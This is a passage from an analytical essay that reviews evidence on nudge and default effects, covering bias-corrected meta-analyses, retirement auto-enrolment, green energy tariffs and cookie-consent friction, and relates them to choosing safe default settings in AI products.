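Most of the corrected averages are below 0.1. One of the highest, 0.17, comes from *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026), which models selective publication together with p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result is significant. It also estimates that p-hacking offset about half of the bias from selective publication. This can happen because p-hacking makes some modest effects that narrowly missed significance publishable, and the literature would otherwise contain mostly large effects that were partly due to chance.

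| Analysis of the nudge data | Method | Corrected average d | Gain if 50% would choose the option anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Assumed moderate selection | 0.31 | 14 points |
| Mertens and colleagues | Assumed severe selection | 0.08 | 4 points |
| Maier and colleagues | RoBMA, all results | 0.04 | 2 points |
| Maier and colleagues | RoBMA, most precise results | 0.11 | 5 points |
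| Szaszi and colleagues | Selection model | −0.01 | None |
| Szaszi and colleagues | Adequately powered studies only | 0.06 | 3 points |
| *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* | Selection and p-hacking together | 0.17 | 8 points |

An average over such different studies may also be meaningless. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn looked up the largest and smallest effects among reminders and among food nudges. The largest food effect, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria sold bigger portions of pasta on some days and customers ate more pasta on those days. The lead scientist told them the study had involved no nudge. The smallest food effect came from an online experiment that tested whether putting vegetarian dishes in their own section of a menu made people less likely to order them.

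The largest reminder effect came from a trial that sent bedtime messages to teenagers. The messages had no significant effect across all 46 participants, but they had a significant effect on the 20 who were non-Hispanic White. Mertens and colleagues included only that subgroup. The original researchers had published the non-significant result for the whole group, so the meta-analysis introduced this bias. Mertens and colleagues had asked them for the figures on the other students but got no reply. Simmons and colleagues argue that nobody trying to forecast the effect of a particular reminder would use an average of such studies, corrected or not.

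A different blog, *How effective is nudging? #2*, raises a related worry about how studies get into such a set. Studies that report a single result and call their intervention a nudge are less likely to have found a small effect, so selecting studies by that label favors larger effects.

Maier and colleagues replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. They agreed that the nudges were very different, but pointed out that they had used Mertens and colleagues' set of studies to check the original claim. They said that in hindsight they would have added "overall" to their title, making it "No Overall Evidence for Nudging". They also stressed that the overall Bayes factor was inconclusive, so it was not evidence against nudges. But they defended the average as the best forecast for a nudge when nothing else is known about it, and as a check on extreme results. If a policymaker asked about the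 bedtime messages, they would combine the effect of 1.18 found in 20 teenagers with the average for similar nudges and forecast 0.07.

They also estimated that true effects have a standard deviation of 0.32 after correcting for bias, slightly below the uncorrected 0.375. Even on the sceptics' own model, about 21.5% of nudges have a true effect above 0.3, which would be large enough to matter to a designer.

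If true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.32, as the same model assumes, about 45% of nudges make people less likely to do what the designer wanted. Yet 91% of the effects in the data are positive. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack raised this problem on his blog, Replication Index, in September 2026. The data contain many small positive effects, few negative ones and a long positive tail. A bell curve centred near zero can produce that pattern only if a great many negative results went unpublished. The same pattern would appear if nudges rarely backfire, most do very little and a minority do a lot. Schimmack argues that the published data can't distinguish between the two explanations, so the near-zero average depends on the assumption that true effects are symmetrical.

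He then calculated the average of only the true effects that go in the intended direction. It is 0.26 under RoBMA and 0.44 under a selection model similar to the one Szaszi and colleagues used. His own method, which makes no assumption about negative effects, gives 0.37 for the positive results, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60. These numbers show that some nudges work, but they are of limited use as forecasts. When effects vary, the positive ones have a positive average even if the overall average is zero, and a designer doesn't know in advance whether a new nudge will be one of them.

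The nudge unit trials can help here because they show the distribution of effects when no results are missing. Of the 243 nudges, 80% had a positive estimated effect and 20% a negative one, compared with only 8% negative in the journal sample. Fourteen of the 243 had significantly negative effects. DellaVigna and Linos found that a single bell curve fitted the data badly and a mixture of two fitted much better, with about 78% of trials centred on an effect of 0.3 points and 22% on 5.1 points.

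This supports Schimmack on the shape of the distribution, since the effects lean positive even in a complete record. It also supports his opponents on the missing studies, because negative results were more than twice as common in the complete record as in the journals. Allowing for a lopsided distribution does not always give a higher corrected average. When DellaVigna and Linos corrected the journal sample, they got 6.3 points with a single bell curve and 3.2 with a mixture.

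How close the nudge units' average effect is to zero depends on the scale. The average rise, from 17.2% to 18.6%, corresponds to a d of about 0.05. But DellaVigna and Linos also averaged the effects in log odds, which gives more weight to gains from a low starting rate, and that average corresponds to a d of about 0.15.

RoBMA is also sensitive to modelling choices. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version, which can handle several results from one study, to 144 effects from 91 studies. The uncorrected average was a benefit of 0.09. RoBMA cut it to zero, and the Bayes factor favoured no average effect by more than 60 to one. But almost all the weight was on the PET regression. With only the selection models, the average was 0.06 and the evidence was inconclusive. For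 the 11 nudge effects, the average fell from 0.35 to 0.17, with an interval from zero to 0.45, and the evidence was inconclusive either way. That is close to the result for structure nudges.

The combined evidence suggests an average nudge effect between zero and about d = 0.2, far below the original estimate of 0.43. The sceptic is roughly right about nudges in general, although some of the estimates are too large to call "near zero".

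### Do defaults share the average?

The sceptical argument is weakest here because the 1.4-point figure from the nudge units doesn't measure the effect of defaults. DellaVigna and Linos deliberately excluded defaults, which they defined as changes to what happens automatically if a person does nothing. Only one nudge unit trial fitted the definition, and they dropped it to keep the remaining nudges comparable. They dropped three default nudges from the journal sample for the same reason.

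Their definition of a default is narrow. It does not cover a clinic booking people in for a flu vaccination, because someone who ignores the appointment still goes unvaccinated. Five of the 26 journal papers therefore still have "default" or "opting out" in their titles, though some are probably included because they also tested another kind of nudge. The journal average of 8.7 points includes a few default-like designs, while the nudge unit average includes almost none.

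The paper's appendix gives the results of the dropped trial, which tested two default changes on 1.3 million people. The changes raised the desired behaviour by 9.4 and 11.2 percentage points, each with a standard error of 0.15. Those effects are about seven and eight times the average for the other nudges in the same complete record. "Choice design" nudges, which in this sample prompt people to make an active choice, are the type closest to a default. They averaged 7.0 points across eight trials, compared with 2.6 points or less for every other type.

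One trial is not much to generalise from. DellaVigna and Linos say that institutional constraints largely rule out default changes in government, so the one that went ahead may have been unusually uncontroversial or promising. But publication bias can't explain its result, because the units recorded every trial and the sample was very large.

Defaults also stand out from other nudges in research on food. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 78 nudges meant to reduce meat eating in canteens and restaurants. Making the plant-based dish the default cut meat consumption by 54% on average, and no other type of nudge had a statistically significant effect. But only 12 of the 78 nudges were defaults, and the summary mentions no correction for publication bias. The comparison between types is more informative than the 54% figure,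 since selective publication would presumably have inflated the measured effects of the other nudges too.

The sceptic's main evidence is a second-order meta-analysis, which is a meta-analysis of meta-analyses. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes one that combines 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. It found that nudges had a small positive average effect, which was indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. It also found no robust moderators, meaning no feature that reliably separated effective nudges from ineffective ones. If nudge type made no reliable difference, there would be no reason to treat defaults differently from other nudges.

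Stehlík's account is second-hand and doesn't name the study or its authors, so this evidence deserves less weight than the other reanalyses. The lack of reliable differences between moderators is also weak evidence that no differences exist, because most of the 14 meta-analyses were of low or critically low quality. Stehlík concludes that researchers can't yet tell effective nudges from statistical artefacts. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, a 2025 review by Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, similarly concludes that the same nudge can work well in one setting and backfire in another, and that nobody can reliably predict which will happen.

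Maier and colleagues' own estimates also count against treating all nudges as one group, since the corrected figure for structure nudges is much higher than the figures for the other two categories. For nudges about money, however, RoBMA gave an average effect of zero and no sign that effects varied from study to study. Simmons and colleagues object that these studies include one that made a particular type of car insurance the default. Taken literally, the result means that this default had no effect, and neither did reminding borrowers that they had signed an honour code. Simmons and colleagues think it more likely that the correction failed, which seems right given how consistently defaults affect retirement saving.

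They also suggest that publication bias could work in the opposite direction for defaults. Researchers may not bother to run or publish a study whose result everyone expects, so some large default effects may never appear in journals. Jachimowicz and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the studies that trim-and-fill added to their set. The idea is reasonable, but nobody has measured how often this happens, and it does not justify assuming that this bias cancels out the ordinary kind.

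### Default results with little room for selection

None of these reanalyses gives a bias-corrected average for defaults alone. The closest is the structure category, which mixes defaults with other designs. Another approach is to look only at default results that would have been made public regardless of the outcome.

Defaults produced gains of 9.4 and 11.2 points in the nudge unit trial, and 11 points in the preregistered 2023 repeat of the organ donor scenario. In the pooled donation data of White and colleagues, the gain was 10 points when people had no time limit. But the default made no difference in the 2023 repeat of the health survey question.

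By contrast, the three default nudges that DellaVigna and Linos dropped from the journal sample had effects of −0.1, 3.9 and 91 points, on 548 people in total. One extreme result can greatly change an average that depends on studies this small.

A gain of about 10 points is a little over a third of the 27-point average in published studies of yes/no choices. It falls within the RoBMA range for structure nudges when about half of people would choose the option anyway. For a company without its own data, 10 points is a better first guess than 27 or zero, provided users face the question. It is probably too low for a setting that most users never open.

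## How long default effects last

Most of the experiments behind that 10-point figure asked people to choose once and recorded the answer within minutes, but a safe default in a product has to protect people for months or years. Persistence is the share of people still on the default after a given time. A default has a lasting effect if a gap remains between people who started under it and a similar group who started under the opposite default. A company can measure persistence from its own settings data, but it needs a comparison group to measure a lasting effect.

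Suppose a company randomly gives half of its new users a safe default and the other half an unsafe one. Each month, 3% of the users still on the safe default leave it, and 2% of the users still on the unsafe one adopt the safe option without any prompting. Nobody switches back. After t months, the gap between the groups is

gap = 0.97^t − (1 − 0.98^t)

| Months | Still on the safe default | Adopted the safe option unprompted | Gap |
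|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 6 | 83.3% | 11.4% | 71.9 points |
| 12 | 69.4% | 21.5% | 47.9 points |
| 24 | 48.1% | 38.4% | 9.7 points |

After two years, 48% of users still have the safe default, but 38% of the other group now have the same protection, so the default accounts for only about 10 points. This estimate assumes that nobody switches back. If users in both groups kept switching in both directions at the same monthly rates, the gap would be 29 points.

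A default's early benefits still count as the gap closes. In this example, the gap averages about 50 points over the two years, and a conversation kept out of a training set in the second month is still out of it in the twenty-fourth. The total benefit therefore depends on how fast the gap closes and whether anything later undoes the early gains. Researchers have studied both questions most thoroughly in retirement saving.

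### Automatic enrolment in pension plans

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, in which employees put a share of their pay into a retirement account and the employer often adds a matching contribution. Traditionally, new employees had to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer deducts a set share of pay, usually between 3% and 6%, unless the employee opts out.

Automatic enrolment in retirement plans has a large early effect on participation, but the effect shrinks over time. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) summarise 25 years of their research in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. At the first company they studied, 37% of employees with 3 to 15 months' tenure took part in the plan under opt-in, compared with 86% under automatic enrolment. At other large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67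 percentage points six months after hiring, but by only 31 to 34 points after 36 months.

That gap narrowed largely because employees under opt-in signed up on their own. At one company, about 55% of them had joined the plan at some point by their second month, and about 80% by their twentieth. So roughly 4% of the remaining non-members joined each month, faster than in the invented example.

Many of these people had probably meant to save all along. In a 2001 survey at a large employer, 68% of employees thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% followed through. At another employer, which moved from active choice to opt-in, participation under opt-in took two and a half years to reach the rate that active choice had reached in three months. A default that pushes people towards something they already want may mostly get them to do it sooner.

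Persistence was also high. At the first company, nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had changed neither their contribution rate nor their investments 3 to 15 months after hiring. But persistence depends on how well the default suits people. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023) concerns a British firm that set its default far higher than usual. After a year, only 25% of employees were still contributing at the default rate, compared with 33% to 71% in earlier studies of 3% defaults over roughly similar periods.

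### The long-run effect on saving

Automatic enrolment makes participation the default, but its purpose is to give employees more money in retirement. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of that extra money remains after accounting for everything employees do later. Some of them had produced early evidence for automatic enrolment.

Choi and colleagues studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment or automatic escalation between 2005 and 2011. Automatic escalation raises an employee's contribution by 1% of pay each year, up to a cap, unless the employee opts out. Each policy applied only to new staff, so the researchers could compare, over five years, 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before it.

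The researchers calculated each employee's remaining balance in the retirement system at the end of the job, assuming a 5% annual investment return, adding the employer contributions the employee got to keep, and subtracting withdrawals. They then worked out the constant contribution rate that would have produced that balance. The average difference in this rate between the two groups is the "steady-state" effect. It is the extra saving per year if the policy applied at every job a person ever held and people behaved in each job as they had in this one.

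| Policy | Companies | Rise in saving, share of income | Rise relative to the comparison group's saving | Rise if more employees had accepted escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment alone | 4 | 0.6% | 19% | Not applicable |
| Escalation added to existing automatic enrolment | 2 | 0.2% | 4% | 0.9% |
| Both at once | 3 | 0.8% | 22% | 1.1% |

These figures come from the December 2024 version. The August version put the effect of escalation alone at 0.3%, and NBER's widely available summary, *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), still gives that number. The last column assumes that employees accepted escalation as often as those in plans run by Vanguard, a large pension administrator.

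In the full calculation, the average effect of automatic enrolment across the nine companies is 0.6% of pay, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, and assuming that 85% of employees accept escalation, would have given 2.6%, more than four times as much.

### Where the saving went

Beshears and colleagues break down the loss for the four companies that introduced automatic enrolment alone, using the August figures:

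| What the estimate takes into account | Rise in saving, share of income |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year only | 2.2% |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8% |
| Also employer contributions that leavers forfeit | 1.5% |
| Also withdrawals | 0.6% |

The drop from 2.2% to 1.8% came from the comparison group catching up. At one company, the enrolled group's savings exceeded the comparison group's by 2.3% of income when the opt-out deadline passed, but by only 0.6% at the end of the first year. Employees were also less passive than earlier models had assumed. At the four companies, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

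The next drop comes from forfeited contributions. An employer's matching money often "vests" only after a set period, and employees who leave earlier lose it. At four of the nine companies, employees kept none of the match if they left within three years and all of it after that. Between 43% and 90% of staff, depending on the company and the group, left within five years. Job changes also weaken the policies directly. At one company, about 20% of new staff had left by the fourth month, before automatic enrolment could affect them. Someone who moves between two companies that automatically increase contributions over time starts again at the initial rate.

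Withdrawals reduced the savings gains from automatic enrolment the most. On average, employees cashed out 42% of their balances when they left a job. Employers could close accounts under $1,000 without asking and send the former employee a cheque, and almost none of that money stayed in the retirement system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the enrolled group cashed out about 9 percentage points more of its savings than the comparison group did.

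Withdrawals account for 0.9 of the 1.6 points lost, more than catch-up and forfeited contributions together. Checking only whether employees had stayed enrolled would have missed this loss, because the default worked as intended until they left their jobs. Beshears and colleagues point out that the withdrawals are not necessarily bad, since people between jobs may badly need the money. But because of the withdrawals, the default added much less to retirement savings than to contributions.

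At the companies with escalation, another cause was that most employees declined it. An influential earlier study had found that about 85% accepted escalation when it was the default, but for all but one plan its data ended before the first scheduled increase, so it mostly counted people who had not yet opted out. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions rose. In a larger sample of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. In Vanguard's plans, the figures were 63%, 63% and 60%. Choi and colleagues suggest the difference may be because employees in their sample found the escalation dates more noticeable.

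The comparison group raised its contributions almost as quickly, so most people who accepted the default escalation would probably have raised theirs anyway.

A software company would repeat the mistake behind the 85% figure if it counted how many users had left a safeguard on before the safeguard first interrupted their work.

### How much weight the shrunken estimate can bear

Choi and colleagues identified 86 automatic policies but could use only nine, so a larger sample might give a different average. The employers did not assign people to groups at random, and staff hired a year apart differed in pay and age. The regressions adjust for such differences, but not for unrecorded ones.

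Several simplifications in the calculation make the effect look larger than it is. It treats all loans against a 401(k) as repaid and money moved to another retirement account as never spent, and it leaves out borrowing elsewhere. In Britain, the government randomly assigned employers with fewer than 30 staff a start date for compulsory automatic enrolment. Beshears and colleagues found that each month of enrolment at these employers added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to unsecured debt, so new debt offset about a fifth of the new saving.

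In *The Edlin factor strikes again*, a 2025 blog discussion, a reader pointed out the 76% cut in the effect and argued that being wrong by a factor of four matters a great deal. The blogger replied that the remaining effect was "still impressive". Both positions are reasonable. A 19% rise in what people save is a good result for a change to a form, but a government that had planned its pension policy around the first-year figures would get far less saving than it expected.

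### What a switching cost of $250 means

Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, reached a similar conclusion using data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. As in earlier studies, automatic enrolment greatly raised participation and contributions at 12 months, but the gains had shrunk by 36 months, when the average increase in saving was modest. Automatic enrolment still lowered inequality in savings, because it had the largest effect on people who would otherwise have saved little.

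Choukhmane then built a model of how people save and spend over their lives, to estimate how strongly the default holds them. In a simplified version, a worker earns w and saves a share s. The default share is d. Satisfaction in the current period is

u((1 − s) × w) if s = d

u((1 − s) × w − k) if s ≠ d

Here u is the satisfaction a worker gets from spending money, and k is the switching cost, which applies only when the worker chooses something other than the default. The worker weighs this cost against the value of having more savings later. Choukhmane estimates k at about $250, the value at which simulated workers stay on the default about as often as real ones do.

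Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* explains that this estimate can stand for the trouble of completing a form, the cost of advice, and the mental work of paying attention and deciding what to save. Nobody pays it as a fee. The estimate doesn't show how much effort and each of the other causes contribute to default effects.

Earlier researchers had estimated switching costs in the thousands of dollars. The estimate is much lower when it accounts for workers' ability to make up missed saving later. Suppose a worker who has to opt in to a retirement plan wants to save $6,000 over three years and does nothing in the first year. If the missed $2,000 could never be made up, only a very large switching cost could explain the delay. But the worker can save $3,000 in each of the next two years instead. Waiting then means only some lost investment growth,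 some tighter budgeting and perhaps some lost employer money, which a new employee might forfeit anyway by leaving early. A much smaller switching cost is therefore enough to explain the delay.

On this account, even a weak default can keep most people for a year if they lose little by waiting to switch. The same small hurdle no longer stops them from switching once the default costs them noticeably more than $250, which may be why so many employees left the 12% default. According to Choukhmane's own summary of the research, the model predicts a negligible long-run effect on wealth except among the lowest earners.

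The figure can't be applied directly to software because it comes from a model of pension decisions, and changing a privacy setting takes far less thought than choosing a savings rate. But a user who would notice no benefit from switching may keep the default even if switching takes ten seconds.

### When the default no longer applies

Some effects of a default show up only after a person has left the place where it applied. Choukhmane followed British workers who changed jobs while the government was phasing in automatic enrolment. Those who moved from an employer that had to enrol its staff to one that didn't yet have to were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's pension plan than otherwise similar job-changers. There was no difference if the new employer also enrolled people automatically.

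These workers may have felt less need to continue because they had already saved more, or they may have expected their new employer to enrol them soon. Among workers whose new employer was not due to start enrolling people within a year, the drop was about 7.5 points and not statistically significant, so this expectation may explain part of the overall drop.

By contrast, *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, by Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, describes an experiment in Afghanistan that randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolment by default raised participation by 40 percentage points. It also changed employees' attitudes to saving, and they were more likely to actively decide to save after the study ended. A default may teach people that they can manage with less take-home pay, or it may let them feel that they have done enough, and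 these two studies don't show which response is more common.

Unhelpful defaults may also have longer-lasting effects than helpful ones. In the game used in *Defaults* (2024), participants repeatedly decided how much to take from a shared resource. Those who saw a selfish default in the first five rounds kept taking more afterwards, and this effect lasted longer than that of a default that encouraged restraint. This result comes from a single laboratory game, so it is only a reason for caution. But if AI products affect people the same way, users who start with an unsafe default may have less safe habits, even after the company corrects it, than if the default had been safe from the start.

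### Green electricity: a default that lasted

The clearest case of a lasting default effect comes from electricity contracts. Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, ran a randomised trial in Germany in which some customers had to opt out of a more expensive green contract and others had to opt in. The green default raised purchases of green contracts nearly tenfold, but the trial did not record how long customers kept them.

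The best source on how long default effects last is a study of two Swiss electricity suppliers with more than 200,000 household customers. Both companies made renewable power the standard option for existing customers, one in 2009 and the other in 2016. At the first company, the share of households on the conventional tariff fell from 97% to 15%, according to the University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change*. In the last year of data, labelled year 6, 80% of households and 71% of small and medium-sized businesses were still on the green tariff. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) describes the effects as largely stable for at least four years.

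This looks like a lasting effect as well as persistence, because hardly anyone chose green power when it was not the default. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2017), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults*, report that just under 2% of households at the second company were on the renewable tariff in 2015, the last year of the conventional default. The study compares the same customers before and after the switch, with no group kept on the old default, so growing interest in green energy could explain a little of the difference but is very unlikely to explain most of it.

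The price gap also narrowed at the same time. In 2015 the renewable tariff cost households 0.03 Swiss francs more per kilowatt-hour than the conventional one. In 2016 it cost only 0.01 francs more, mainly because the conventional tariff became more expensive. Some customers who refused the renewable tariff at the old premium might have chosen it at the new one even without a default.

The small premium probably helped the default to last. A household using 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about 40 francs extra, which gives it little reason to study the options. The heaviest users had more to gain from leaving the green tariff, but they accepted it only slightly less often than the lightest users (82% compared with 86%).

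Pension savers, by contrast, had repeated occasions to reconsider, because they changed jobs, had their deductions raised and could see their take-home pay fall. A Swiss household could stay in the same home for decades without anything prompting it to check its tariff again. Savers could also undo past saving by cashing out their pensions, but a household that switches back to conventional power doesn't undo its earlier purchases of green power.

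Customers on the green tariff also did not use disproportionately more electricity, as they might have if they had felt that clean power gave them licence to. It is less certain whether emissions fell. The study's estimate that a similar default could save Germany about 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide assumes an 80% default effect and depends on what the green contracts replace.

Defaults last less well where companies compete for customers. Germany opened its electricity market in 1998, and households there can choose among 124 providers on average. Kaiser, Bernauer and colleagues (2020) found in *The Power of Green Defaults* that green defaults tend to stick there too. But after two decades, only about 28% of German customers were still on their local supplier's basic tariff, which applies if they do nothing and is usually among the most expensive. Another 41% had picked a different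 tariff from the same supplier, so most customers were still with their default company.

How quickly people leave a default therefore seems to depend on how often something gives them a reason to look at the setting again. Users have few such reasons with a chatbot's data setting, as with the Swiss tariff, while approval prompts keep reminding an agent's users of the setting, and some users switch the prompts off as they gain experience.

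## How the effort of opting out changes the result

Once a user has a reason to look at a setting, the effort of changing it starts to matter. This effort, called friction, is the time, steps and attention needed to leave a default. The user has to find the control, understand what it does and change it. Afterwards, the product may keep asking them to reconsider.

*Cookiescanner* (2023), a paper about a tool that detects consent notices on websites, lists five ways a design can steer people. Obstruction makes a process harder, sneaking hides information, and nagging interrupts what the person was trying to do. Interface interference makes some options more visible than others, and forced action makes people do something before they can use a service. Critics call such designs "dark patterns" when they work against the user.

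### Effort, inattention and agreement

People keep a default because changing it takes effort (friction), because they never think about the setting (inattention), or because they prefer it (agreement). A company's settings data look the same for all three groups, but the groups respond differently when the design changes.

| Why the person stays | If leaving becomes easier | If the product makes them choose |
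|---|---|---|
| Friction: they want to leave, but not enough to make the effort | They leave | They leave |
| Inattention: they never think about the setting | They stay | They choose what they prefer, which may be either option |
| Agreement: they prefer the default | They stay | They stay |

Suppose a company randomly gives new users one of three versions of a safe setting. In the first, turning it off takes five steps, and 95% of users keep it. In the second, turning it off takes one step, and 85% keep it. In the third, users must answer a question to choose a setting, and 50% choose the safe one. Effort then accounts for about 10 of the 95 points, inattention for about 35 and agreement for about 50. The split is rough, because the wording of the question affects the answers and some people will click anything to get past it.

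Experiments on cookie banners provide some of the evidence on effort that the 2019 meta-analysis of defaults lacked. Cookie banners ask a website's visitors to accept or refuse cookies, which are small files stored in the browser, often to track people for advertising. Researchers can make refusing take more effort, without changing the options, by moving the refuse button to a second page.

### Moving the refuse button

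Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they visited during their normal browsing, showing each person every design four times. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 percentage points when the notice blocked the website and by 23 points when it did not. Participants could still refuse on a later page, but 93% of their interactions with the notices never went past the first page.

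Most of the participants were young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list. An email had explained to them how the notices worked. Nouwens and colleagues therefore regard their results as a best case and expect the average person to find such notices harder to handle.

Other small studies did not always agree. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl et al., 2021) found no significant effect of hiding the refuse option among 228 British users. But 94% of people accepted cookies when the design favoured acceptance, so there were probably too few refusals for an extra obstacle to reduce them noticeably.

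Bielova, Litvine and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,947 people in France for *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (2024). The French data protection authority took part to gather evidence for its decisions on banner design. Participants visited three invented shopping sites, which they believed were real, and looked for facts such as a product's battery life. On the first site, 17% refused or customised cookies when the accept and decline buttons were equally prominent, but only 4% did when the decline option was on a second page.

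In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested consent banners in the conditions closest to ordinary use. Their browser extension replaced the banners that 563 Americans saw, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of normal browsing. The extension passed each choice on to the website where it could, so participants' decisions had real consequences.

| Study | Participants | Refused, button on first page | Refused, button on a later page | Share of refusals lost |
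|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | 40 in the US | 45% | 23% | 49% |
| Bielova and colleagues (including people who customised) | 3,947 in France, across six designs | 17% | 4% | 76% |
| Farronato and colleagues, assigned sites | 563 in the US | 24% | 6% | 74% |
| Farronato and colleagues, normal browsing | The same 563 | 14% | 5% | 67% |

The first row uses the refusal rates that Bielova and colleagues give for the earlier study. Refusal rates fell by 9 to 22 percentage points, and the drops differ mainly because the starting rates do. But in the two larger studies, hiding the button reduced refusals by between two-thirds and three-quarters. The logistic conversion gives a d of between 0.56 and 0.88 for the four rows, so a single extra page has about as much effect as the average default in published studies.

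The effect is just as strong in the other direction. When Farronato and colleagues hid the "accept all" button instead, cookie acceptance fell from 65% to 19% on the assigned sites and from 61% to 18% in normal browsing. About seven in ten people who would have accepted cookies did not when accepting took more clicks.

Opening the settings page added about four seconds, which is worth roughly four cents at the average American wage. That is far less than the $250 that Choukhmane estimated for changing a pension contribution. People give up an option to avoid so little effort only if they care little about it or don't realise it is still available.

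On the assigned sites, hiding the refuse button cut refusals by 18 points but raised acceptance by only 8. Most of the other people who no longer refused closed the banner or accepted some kinds of cookies. Closing the banner was often a mistake, because 52% of participants believed it meant refusing, while American websites normally treat it as acceptance by default.

### Ticked boxes and other kinds of effort

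In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) tested cookie banner designs on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. One banner listed four optional kinds of cookies with a box for each. Among visitors who submitted a choice, 0.16% accepted all four when the boxes started empty, and 84% did when the boxes started ticked. Data from about 2,000 websites, shared by a company that supplies consent banners, showed a similar gap, from 6% to 99%.

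This design changed the default and the effort together. With empty boxes, accepting everything took four ticks and refusing took none. With ticked boxes, accepting took no effort and refusing meant unticking all four. When the same site showed plain "accept" and "decline" buttons, about 72% of those who answered accepted. Neither the 0.16% nor the 84% therefore shows how many people wanted cookies.

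The gap also looks smaller when visitors who ignored the banner are counted. Pre-ticked boxes led about 30% of phone users and 10% of desktop users to accept everything, compared with less than 0.1% of visitors who saw empty boxes.

Utz and colleagues also tested how easily people notice a banner. About 37% of visitors responded to a box in the bottom left corner, compared with 3% for a thin bar at the top of the page. In a small follow-up survey, 28 of 94 people thought that declining cookies would keep them out of the website, which would discourage them from refusing even if the button were large.

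Changes in colour and order mattered less than extra clicks. Farronato and colleagues found that putting "accept all" at the top or greying out the other options raised acceptance by at most 4 percentage points. Bielova and colleagues found that highlighting the accept button had no effect, but highlighting the decline button doubled refusals to 34%. Labelling the buttons "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked" raised refusals to 47%. The experiment did not establish why. Half of those who accepted cookies said they did so out of habit, and an unfamiliar banner may have interrupted that habit.

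Habits also carried over from one site to the next. Bielova and colleagues showed everyone the neutral banner on the third website. Of those who had seen two banners with a hidden decline option, 10% refused or customised, compared with 19% of those who had seen neutral banners throughout. The three visits took place within minutes of each other, so the experiment can't show how long the habit lasts.

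The evidence on repeated requests is less clear. Farronato and colleagues (2026) showed some participants a banner at most every 10 minutes and others at most every hour, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. But participants increasingly closed banners without answering as the week went on. In the study's economic model, a single choice for the whole browser is better for users than any banner design because it removes the repeated requests. Farronato and colleagues estimate that it would benefit users 150% more than banning manipulative banners.

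### Apple's tracking prompt

In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to get people's permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, people who didn't want tracking had to find a setting and change it. The new rule reversed the default and also made the choice easier, because people could answer a question instead of searching through menus.

About 44% of people who saw the prompt agreed to tracking in 2024, according to a report by AppsFlyer, a company that measures app advertising, which Farronato and colleagues cite. The rest refused, although the old setting had already let them do so, which suggests that effort or inattention had kept many people from opting out. But Farronato and colleagues point out that the prompt lists the refusal first and that its wording discourages sharing. The difference in opt-out rates between the old setting and the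 prompt therefore combines the effects of the default, the effort, the order of the buttons and the wording.

Academic estimates of how many people agree to share data are higher. When the design did not push people either way, 61% to 65% accepted all cookies in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, 83% accepted them from the neutral banner in France, and 77% did in another laboratory study. Farronato and colleagues suspect that people also consider phone data, such as location, more sensitive than browsing data.

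The consent rate can change depending on who is counted, even when people's behaviour is the same. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 300 have told their phones to block all tracking requests and 200 have not been asked yet. If 220 of the remaining 500 agree, the consent rate is 44% among those who saw the question but 22% among all users. Cookie studies face a similar problem in deciding whether to count people who close or ignore the banner.

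### What keeps people on a search engine

Apple's prompt can't separate inattention from the other reasons people stay with a default. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) designed a field experiment to do that in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google, and used a browser extension to record their searches until two months after the first survey.

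One group had to choose a default search engine and then received detailed instructions for setting it. This removed most of the effort and all of the inattention, yet only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing, while 14% of Bing users switched to Google. Nearly all the Google users thought they already had what they wanted, whereas many iPhone users evidently did not want tracking. The effect of active choice therefore depends heavily on how many people agree with the existing default.

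That agreement was not always well informed. Allcott and colleagues offered another group of Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% did. Of those who switched, 33% kept Bing when they could then choose freely. Many said it was better than they had expected or that they had got used to it.

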